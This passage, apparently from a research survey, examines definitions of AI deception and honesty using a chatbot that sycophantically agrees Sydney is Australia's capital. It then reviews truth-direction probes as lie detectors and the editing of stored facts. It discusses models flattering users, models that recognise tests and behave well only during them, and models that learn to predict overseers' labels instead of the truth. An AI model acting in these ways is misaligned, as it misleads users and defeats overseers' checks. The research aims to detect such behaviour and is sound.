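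This test seems to give the right answer for both kinds of chatbot, but the atlas could change more than the chatbot's information. A chatbot that knew the answer and was flattering the user might stop once the conversation contained proof that the user was wrong. The test would then wrongly count the earlier flattery as sincere. Like Clark's test, it also has trouble with back-up causes. Suppose a user correctly says "Canberra", and the chatbot agrees because of what it has stored about Australia. If it would have agreed with the user even after seeing evidence for Sydney, the test implies that it did not believe its true statement.

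### Belief as a best guess

Definitions meant to avoid claims about the speaker's mind sometimes still depend on what the speaker believes. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) notes that researchers still don't know whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models, and so leaves intent out of its definition. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, also leave out intention and build on the signalling tradition. Their definition requires that the receiver act rationally on some belief and that the action actually or potentially benefit the signaller. But it also requires the receiver's belief to be "objectively misaligned with the signaler's belief", which means the signaller must have beliefs. If the definition required only that the receiver's belief be false, it would count every mistake that benefits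 the signaller as deception.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make belief a matter of probability. They give the agent its own model of the world, which may differ from how the world is. An answer y to a question about some fact Y is honest if no other answer is more probable on the agent's model, given what it has observed:

Pr(Y = y given the observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ given the observations), for every possible answer ŷ

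This allows for honest mistakes. For example, a football referee may wrongly think the linesmen have taken bribes and overrule them when they are right.

The user's message is one of the chatbot's observations, so whether it is honest to agree with the user can depend on how far the chatbot trusts users. Suppose the chatbot would otherwise give Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. If it assumes users are twice as likely to say "Sydney" when Sydney is the capital as when Canberra is, the message raises Sydney's probability to 1/3, and agreeing is dishonest. If it assumes they are five times as likely, the probability rises to 5/9, and agreeing is honest. To apply the definition to a real model, researchers would need a way to extract these probabilities, and they would have to assume, as Friedl and colleagues do, that the model divides up the world the same way its developers do.

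Developers' rules for their models also refer to beliefs or intentions. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. Persuasive essays and role-play are exempt because they aren't sincere assertions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instructed models not to mislead users by intentionally making untrue statements or deliberately withholding information. Because OpenAI's rule depends on intention, a chatbot with no mental states could never break it. Such a chatbot would break Anthropic's rule, which depends on belief, whenever it asserted anything, unless its assertions didn't count as sincere.

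### What the definitions require of the speaker

Smith and colleagues are interested in what they call strategic deception, which they compare with less demanding kinds found in animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by looking like a stick. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any thought of what its owner will believe. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs in order to change what the opponent thinks. To tell these last two cases apart, Smith and colleagues suggest seeing what happens when the audience is clearly sceptical. A dog that keeps whining at a sceptical owner has probably just learned a habit.

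The table compares what each definition requires and how it applies to the chatbot's "Sydney".

| Definition | What it requires of the speaker | Verdict on "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | Nothing mental, only a benefit | Deceptive if such replies regularly mislead users at their expense |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Nothing mental, only a function | Deceptive if training favoured the reply because it misinformed people |
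| Kenton and colleagues | Nothing mental, only an objective | Deceptive if the user's response brings reward |
| Evans and colleagues, on truthfulness | Nothing | A negligent falsehood |
| Park and colleagues | Nothing mental, only a pattern of behaviour | Deceptive if it belongs to a pattern |
| Evans and colleagues, on honesty | A state with content | Dishonest unless the chatbot had come to believe it |
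| Sahbane and colleagues | A state with content, which behaviour defines | Deceptive if contrary evidence would not have changed the reply and the chatbot aimed at the user's response |
| Chen and colleagues | A state with content | Deceptive if the chatbot believed otherwise and stood to benefit |
| Friedl and colleagues | A state with content, in the form of probabilities | Dishonest if Canberra was still more probable |
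| Smith and colleagues, on strategic deception | Episode-specific causation | Deceptive if the chatbot said it because of its effect on the user's beliefs |

None of these definitions requires beliefs that a system can gain or lose one at a time. Even honesty in Evans and colleagues' sense, which requires a yes or no for every statement, could rest on a single mechanism that produces all the answers, as Network A's output unit does. These definitions therefore don't support the second step of the argument against belief-based honesty. That step requires showing that only something functionally discrete could have content or count as a belief.

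The argument is stronger against the definition of strategic deception, which contains the word "because", so applying it requires identifying which of several possible causes produced the reply. The argument is also stronger against the traditional definition of lying, which depends on the speaker's intention.

### What is lost without the speaker's beliefs

Definitions that leave out belief were meant to distinguish deception from error, but they can count a mistake learned in training as deception. Chen and colleagues say that a false statement is like a strategy if it becomes more likely when it is rewarded, recurs in similar situations and influences what the receiver believes and does. These criteria exclude random errors but not learned ones. If the people who rated a chatbot's replies all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the chatbot might learn to say "Sydney" to everyone.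 That reply would meet all three criteria even if the chatbot had no other information about the capital.

Evans and colleagues can reply that the user loses the same quiz point either way. As they put it, the harms of lying don't depend on whether the system believes its claims. Kenton and colleagues add a practical reason to care about benefit: developers can change what benefits the system. But developers would want to fix the two chatbots differently, by giving one better information and giving the other, which already has that information, a reason to use it. A defender of belief-free definitions can tell the two apart by asking a neutral question, without calling the answer a belief, though this won't identify a chatbot whose user has really persuaded it.

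Another difficulty is that people often blame or punish a speaker for a falsehood because she meant to deceive, and Evans and colleagues accept that it is unclear how this would apply to AI systems. They propose holding someone else responsible, such as a developer who built the system carelessly or a person who told it to mislead. Negligence suits this purpose because a court can find a manufacturer negligent without asking what its product intended. This approach cannot find that the AI system itself did wrong, but that may not matter if an AI system cannot properly be blamed.

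Leaving the speaker's beliefs out of a definition of honesty makes it harder to predict what an AI will do, and this is the loss that matters most for safety. Suppose two chatbots tell the same user that Australia's capital is Sydney, one because it has come to believe it and the other only to be agreeable. If the user then asks each to book a flight to the Australian parliament, the first may book Sydney and the second Canberra. A definition that gives both replies the same label gives no reason to expect this difference. Friedl and colleagues point out more generally that knowing how an agent represents the world can help predict what it will do in situations unlike its training.

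They also prove that training based only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest model, however much correct feedback it uses, unless something in the training favours honesty. Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty, because an agent rewarded for being right does best by giving its best guess. But suppose engineers train a model to say whether computer code is correct, and every label they give is right. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineers would say. Both strategies get full reward in training, and they give different answers only on code whose faults the engineers would miss. A truthfulness standard that relies on the same engineers would miss the same faults.

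Defenders can reply that patterns of behaviour also support predictions. If a chatbot has agreed with mistaken users in six out of ten tests, we can expect it to do so again, whatever it believes. Park and colleagues ask only that a way of describing AI systems make falsifiable predictions, and theirs does. Smith and colleagues agree that this is enough for some problems. Developers can measure sycophancy and train against it without deciding whether it is deception. Patterns of behaviour are much less useful for a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them, because its test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour at other times.

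## The search since 2022 for a direction that marks truth

If a model can detect that it is being tested, its behaviour may not show what it takes to be true, but its activations might. Since 2022 researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as truth from a model's activations. Most look for a truth direction, along which activations for true statements separate from those for false ones, as they do in Network A.

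### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer. They usually record them at the last word or the full stop, because by then attention has brought in information from the whole statement. The simplest probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a mass-mean probe, uses the difference between two averages:

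θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average of the activations for the true statements and μ⁻ is the average for the false ones, so θ points from false to true. To classify a new statement with activations x, the probe measures how far x lies along θ from m, the midpoint between the two averages:

score(x) = θ · (x − m)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false".

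This example uses two activations per token, though real models have thousands. Suppose two true statements have the activations (4, 3) and (2, 5), and two false ones have (2, 1) and (0, −1). The averages are (3, 4) and (1, 0), so their difference is θ = (2, 4) and their midpoint is m = (2, 2). A new statement at (3, 3) scores 2 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 6, so the probe classifies it as true. It classifies a statement at (1, 2), which scores −2, as false.

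Researchers often judge a probe by its AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. Where researchers read the activations can affect the AUC. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" end in different words, so a probe that reads the last word may partly detect the word itself. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) avoids this by reading at the full stop. Reading at the last word gave an average AUC of 0.534 before the model had computed anything.

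### The first probes

Labelled statements limit a probe to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to do without the labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version is true, so the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the probe gives to the two versions should add up to 1. Training therefore reduces

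consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

A probe could get this down to zero by answering 0.5 every time, so Burns and colleagues add a second term:

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The total loss is 0.25 if the probe answers 0.5 for both versions, but 0.01 if it answers 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. To stop the probe from just detecting the words "Yes" and "No", the method first subtracts each version's average activations from that version's activations.

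CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It did worse, at 61.7%, on GPT-J, the tested model that works most like today's chatbots. Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations therefore still carried information about the right answers when its output was wrong. On a belief-based account, lying involves this kind of mismatch, but a model that continues a list of wrong answers may be imitating the list rather than asserting anything.

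Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to training on labelled statements and used a small neural network as the probe. They wrote 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data. The probes averaged 71% accuracy on one model and 83% on another. When the first model was shown a few examples and asked directly whether statements were true, it was right only about 54% of the time.

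Azaria and Mitchell titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", but they explain how a model could produce a statement that its activations mark as false without having lied. A model writes one token at a time and cannot take any back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", perhaps because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, it is hard to finish the sentence truthfully. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. A probe that reads the end of that sentence might detect the error, but the model's activations may not have marked any error when it chose the word "smallest". The signal would support an accusation of lying only if it were present while the model was still choosing what to say.

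### Probes that read "not" backwards

The first serious test of these methods used negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both kinds of probe for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. Their versions of Azaria and Mitchell's probes classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37–41% of negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", where guessing would have got about half right. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

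CCS did no better, with an accuracy of 50–57%. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned to detect "not", giving an average probability of at least 0.97 to statements without it and less than 0.04 to statements with it. Since exactly one statement in each pair contained "not", these probabilities satisfied both parts of the loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes that once researchers remove the most obvious difference between the two statements, the next most obvious difference is knowledge, when it may be something else.

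Better data would not fully solve this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that almost coincide with truth in any set of statements people can label, such as being commonly believed or appearing in textbooks. Requiring consistency doesn't single out truth either, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1. Confusing truth with common belief would be particularly bad for a lie detector. A model could represent that most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia without representing Sydney as the capital. If it then answered "Sydney", a probe that tracked common belief would classify the false answer as sincere.

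They also argue that a probe can be accurate without reading the model's beliefs. Suppose someone's uncle is always wrong about share prices, and the nephew makes good forecasts by reversing whatever he says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes them nor acts on them. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for belief, one of which is that the system itself uses the representation. To test for this, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model does.

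### Changing a model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark made such changes in LLaMA-2 models. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negations, which let them separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although this makes the statement false. For negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. A probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets like this, so truth probes that succeed on them must be detecting something other than probability.

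In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. The wording of the statements does not explain this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording alone, and it scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, compared with 0.97 for the published probes. But a probe trained on "x is larger than y" did poorly on "x is smaller than y", scoring only 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion one. In the smaller model, the probe's direction may have tracked whether the larger number came first.

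For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark gave a model two Spanish statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and asked it to label a third. While the model processed the third statement, they added the truth direction to its activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled the direction so that, by the probe's measure, adding it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. In the table, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the wrong label as it normally is in the right one. The results are for the 13-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression is a standard method for finding the direction that best separates the labelled examples.

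| Direction learned from | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods produced probes of similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, but the difference of averages changed the model's answers far more. This supports the point about the uncle, because a direction can classify statements well even if the model makes little use of it. The direction for likely text, in the last row, also had a large effect, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. True Spanish statements tend to be probable, with a correlation of 0.95, so part of the effect in the other rows may come from probability.

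Even so, directions learned from statements about cities changed how the model judged statements about Spanish. The directions influence the model's output, unlike the internal state of a smoke alarm with a rewired speaker, which does not affect what the speaker plays. The experiment shows this influence only for labelling a statement when asked, which is a different task from deciding what to assert.

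### A second direction for negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the trouble with negation by adding a second direction. In their model, the activations for a statement are roughly

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for that set of statements, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both cases. The polarity direction t_P separates them too, but it reverses when the statement contains "not".

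The probe from the numerical example fails in this way if μ = (2, 2), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). It learned θ = (2, 4) from affirmative statements only.

| Statement | Activations | Score along θ | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany (true) | (3, 4) | 10 | 1 |
| Berlin is the capital of France (false) | (1, 0) | −10 | −1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France (true) | (3, 0) | −6 | 1 |
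| Berlin is not the capital of Germany (false) | (1, 4) | 6 | −1 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong, while t_G gets all four right. The second activation is high whenever the statement mentions both Berlin and Germany, with or without "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested that some probes pick up such a "close association" between words.

Whether a probe trained on affirmative statements reads negated ones correctly depends on which direction is longer. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, multiplying the affirmative truth direction by the negated one gives

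(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

When t_P is longer, as it is here, the result is negative and the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. When the two are equally long, the probe can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones, and when t_G is longer, it labels them correctly. Marks and Tegmark had seen this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in the opposite direction from their negations, then at right angles to them, and in later layers in the same direction.

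Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the change across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all the negated statements. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. So the model may need two directions only partway through its processing. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also finds that truth is easiest to read in the middle layers.

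This doesn't account for every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes misclassified negated statements in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should have been dominant. Their probes were small neural networks instead of directions, so they may have learned more accidental features of the training statements.

Learning both directions produced a better lie detector. *Truth is Universal* reports that it was 95% accurate on scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B itself produced lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. This is encouraging because the detector was trained only on simple statements. However, Bürger and colleagues accept that t_G may be a combination of several features that the model does not use as a unit. If so, those features could stop occurring together in a new kind of text.

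### Where truth directions stop working

Poulis and colleagues next made the statements harder to judge, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on similar statements about only two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the right answer, but along a different direction.

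Arithmetic gave mixed results. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUC of 0.96 on facts about cities, which is high for such different material. But probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The model may not have worked out the longer sums by the time it reached the full stop, which would leave no judgement for a probe to find. Chatbots often write out intermediate steps for such problems, and a probe on the bare statement would miss any judgement they reach that way.

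The direction also depends on what the model is doing with the statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statements alone. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. A person can likewise read a sentence without considering whether it is true. This dependence on the task is a problem for lie detection, because a model that writes a falsehood is neither just reading a statement nor answering a question about one. The four models in the study had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

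Small changes to a statement's text can also affect a probe's results. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes, including a version of Azaria and Mitchell's, on altered statements and concluded that the truth signals rely on superficial resemblance.

### How much one direction leaves out

Vicidomini, an independent researcher, compared a single direction with a full probe that can use all the activations. The study covers 14 small models and uses pairs of statements that differ in one word. For common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B knew, the single direction had an AUC of 0.938 and the full probe had 0.989. For more obscure facts, the scores were 0.792 and 0.854. Vicidomini interprets this to mean that truth lies mostly along one direction when a model knows the facts and spreads over more directions when it does not.

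Vicidomini tested this across models by measuring how many of 200 facts each model could complete correctly. The table shows the results for four model families.

| Model | Facts known | One direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
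| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

Vicidomini concludes that within each family the gap shrinks as knowledge grows. The two Llama models and the two larger Qwen models fit this, but the smallest Qwen model does not. In Granite the gap grows slightly with knowledge, and the Gemma model that knew slightly less had a much smaller gap than the other. The gap also measures only how much the full probe gains by using more than one direction, not how many directions there are. A better test would compare facts that a single model knows with facts of the same kind that it doesn't.

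Varying the statements had a clearer effect. When Vicidomini mixed the obscure facts with questions about common misconceptions, the single direction's score fell to 0.638, while the full probe still scored 0.841. Different kinds of fact seem to need somewhat different directions, which fits a 2026 proposal by Zhuofan Ying and colleagues that truth directions range from general to specific.

### Why training produces a truth direction

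On Shea's account of representation, to say that a language model represents truth, we would need to show that tracking truth helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain how it could in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They hypothesize that falsehoods tend to occur together. A text that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers that the first claim is false can better predict the second.

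They tested this with a small transformer and sequences of four items, such as a country, its capital, a person and that person's nationality. In a fraction ρ of the sequences both answers were correct, and in the rest both were random. Registering whether the first answer is correct helps to predict the second. If there are very many possible answers, the saving in prediction error is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

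This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the network developed a truth direction. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, and the direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. When every sequence was true, this network developed no such direction.

A simplified version of the network shows how the direction can work. When the network reads "France", it adds a signal for the expected answer, "Paris". It then subtracts a signal for the actual answer when it reads it. The two signals largely cancel out if the answer is "Paris", but both remain if it is "Rome", so false statements leave larger activations than true ones. A normalisation step then scales all activations to the same total length, which turns the difference in size into a difference in direction and makes the network more confident about the next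 fact after a true statement.

The mechanism in a large model is probably more complicated, but some of the predictions still hold. When asked about someone's language, Llama-3-8B assigned about 4.5 times as much probability to the correct answer if the statements before the question were true as it did if they were false. Adding the truth direction to its activations after false statements tended to raise that probability.

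So tracking truth can help a model predict text, and Llama-3-8B seems to use the result. In the small network, however, "true" means only what appears most often in the training text. A direction like this would mark a widespread misconception as true, which makes it a poor guide to the facts. It could still be a sign of belief, since beliefs can be false. A more serious complication is that the direction also helps the model identify what kind of text it is continuing. After several false statements, the model may add another because such texts usually continue that way, without aiming to mislead anyone.

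### A sentence about its own probe

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe of any kind can capture truth. The counterexample is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs "false", the sentence is true, and if it outputs "true", the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a complete definition of its own truth.

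Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps with some such sentences. If "This sentence is not true" scores x, it should also score 1 − x, so x must be ½. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" has no consistent score. Any score below 0.5 makes it true, so it should score 1, and any other score makes it false, so it should score 0. Jansma also trained a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B. It classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, but its scores for sentences about the probe itself followed no clear pattern.

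The argument shows that no probe can be right about every sentence of English. But honesty depends on what a speaker believes, so a lie detector needs a direction that marks what the model takes to be true, even when the model is mistaken. A probe that outputs "false" for Jansma's sentence makes an error, but this involves no contradiction. People can't be right about every sentence either. If Henry believes the sentence "Henry does not believe this sentence", he is wrong, and if he doesn't believe it, he fails to believe something true. He still has beliefs about other things, and he can still lie about them.

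### What a shared direction adds to the 1990 argument

Ramsey and colleagues held that the networks which store "dogs have fur" have nothing in common that would support predictions. One candidate for a common feature is that each network places the statement on the true side of its own truth direction. From this we can predict that a model will label the statement "true" and, if Ravfogel and colleagues are right, that it will be more confident of the facts that come after it. Within one model, the same direction can separate true from false statements about cities, Spanish words and sums, so the statements the model treats as true also have something in common.

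Some evidence suggests that the similarity extends across models. *Social Priors* (2026) learned a truth direction from Qwen3-32B using the method of Bürger and colleagues, then applied it unchanged to 15 further-trained versions of the model, where its AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00. These versions share a parent, so their weights were already similar. Vicidomini compared models from six families, finding a separate truth direction for each category of fact in each model and measuring the angles between that model's directions. The pattern of angles agreed to some degree in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after a correction for measurement error. Like Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, these models have different weights but similar internal arrangements.

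A truth direction is much weaker evidence that a model has standing beliefs, because researchers read it from activations, which Ramsey and colleagues thought too short-lived to be beliefs. It is therefore evidence of occurrent judgement, meaning what the model judges at that moment, which matters more to whether the model is lying. But like the direction in Network A, it doesn't show which stored fact led to a verdict.

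Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small network that learned facts first and developed a truth direction later, by comparing new statements with those facts. If language models work similarly, the information about Canberra is stored in the weights, and the direction only indicates whether a statement agrees with it. An engineer who deleted that information might leave the truth direction intact, but the direction would stop marking "Sydney" as false.

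## Whether single facts can be removed from a language model or traced in its reasoning

Ramsey and colleagues found nothing in their networks that could be removed separately, or be active while something else was inactive. Researchers can now look for both properties in language models by rewriting one fact and checking what else changes, or by tracing the steps from a question to its answer. The results differ between facts stored in the weights during training, such as the capital of Australia, and facts given in the prompt, such as "Greg is a nurse", which the model holds only in its activations while it processes that text.

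### Rewriting one stored fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Using a method called causal tracing, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely, and then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones made it more likely again. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that recovery came through the MLPs, the feedforward networks that follow attention in each layer.

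They inferred that a middle-layer MLP works as a memory. It receives a key, which is a pattern of activation for the subject, and returns a value, which is a pattern for what the model has stored about that subject. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), takes the subject's key k\*, searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris", and changes the MLP's weights W to

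Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the correction needed for the Space Needle's entry. C records how the keys in a large sample of text overlap, and C⁻¹k\* determines how much of the correction also applies to other subjects.

Suppose keys have only two numbers, and Australia's key is (1, 0) while New Zealand's is (0.6, 0.8). If an engineer made the correction along Australia's own key, New Zealand's entry would receive 60% of it. When C is computed from these two keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75). Its product with Australia's key is 1 and with New Zealand's is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so only Australia's entry changes. A third subject not included in C, with the key (0, 1), would still receive −75% of the correction. Real keys have thousands of numbers, but a language model stores facts about far more subjects than that, so ROME can only keep the total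 disturbance small. A clean change to one entry is possible when keys don't overlap, as in the four-weight memory.

The key also represents a subject, not a whole proposition. Questions about Australia's capital and its largest city use much the same key, so editing one answer can change the other. ROME tries to prevent this by keeping the model's continuations of phrases like "The Space Needle is a" roughly the same.

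*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the memory to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts the closest fit across all the edits. With MEMIT, "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. We would normally say that someone who accepts both sentences holds a single belief, so each edit changes something smaller than a belief.

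### What an edit does to other facts

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested how editing one fact in a model changes its other answers. If an edit adds a sibling for the musician Prince, the model should also change its answer about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded that label. Its answer about the name of Prince's mother should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL after edits by ROME, MEMIT and MEND (a method that trains a second network to work out the changes).

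| What the question is about | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Facts that follow by a logical rule, such as that siblings are siblings of each other | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new object, such as the profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Facts that lead to the subject, such as the siblings of the label's founder | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

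The first row matters most for functional discreteness. Henry forgot only where the car keys were, but after an edit GPT-2 XL got more than 60% of the other questions about the same subject wrong. The remaining rows are weaker evidence against separate beliefs, because Ramsey and colleagues allowed that Henry could learn that the keys are in the refrigerator without concluding that they aren't in his pocket. Similarly, a model that misses the consequences of a new fact could still have gained that fact as a separate belief.

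Two larger models, LLaMA (7 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), gave more right answers when the prompt stated the new fact after the words "Imagine that" than they did after a ROME edit. For well-known subjects, LLaMA with the prompt kept 78% of the facts that should have stayed the same, compared with 21% after an edit, and got 57% of the logical consequences right, compared with 22%. LLaMA can therefore use one new fact and keep most others, so at least part of the damage must come from the editing method. But a prompt leaves the stored fact in place, so this result doesn't show that the fact could be removed from the model.

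ROME's results improved with model size, and the largest model it edited, GPT-NeoX, kept 51% of the facts about well-known subjects that the edits should have left unchanged. But when *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT repeatedly to GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, one fact at a time, the model's answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse.

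### Where a fact is and where to change it

A successful edit may not show that the engineer found where the model stored the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J got right and compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well the editing method ROME worked there. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was almost as unhelpful when they tried to erase a fact without replacing it.

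They suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers and that a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others supply. If so, an edit can succeed in a layer that never held the fact. A successful edit would then show that an engineer can put a new answer in one place, but not that the old answer was stored in one place. Ramsey and colleagues were asking about the old kind of answer, which a network learns in training.

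### Whether the old fact is gone

Newer editing methods score well on standard tests, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on whether these scores reflect a change in what the model has stored. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. After an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". This is weak evidence by itself, because unedited models make similar mistakes. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B favoured "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Liu and colleagues made the edit with the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and the models then answered that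 her mother language was English. The edits seem to have linked the name to the word without storing any claim about how the two are related.

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested methods for editing facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One recent method, AlphaEdit, scored 96% when the test supplied the earlier tokens of the right answer and 78% when the model had to write the whole answer itself. When a multiple-choice test offered the old and new answers side by side, models edited by AlphaEdit and two other methods chose the new answer much less often, and often went back to the old one.

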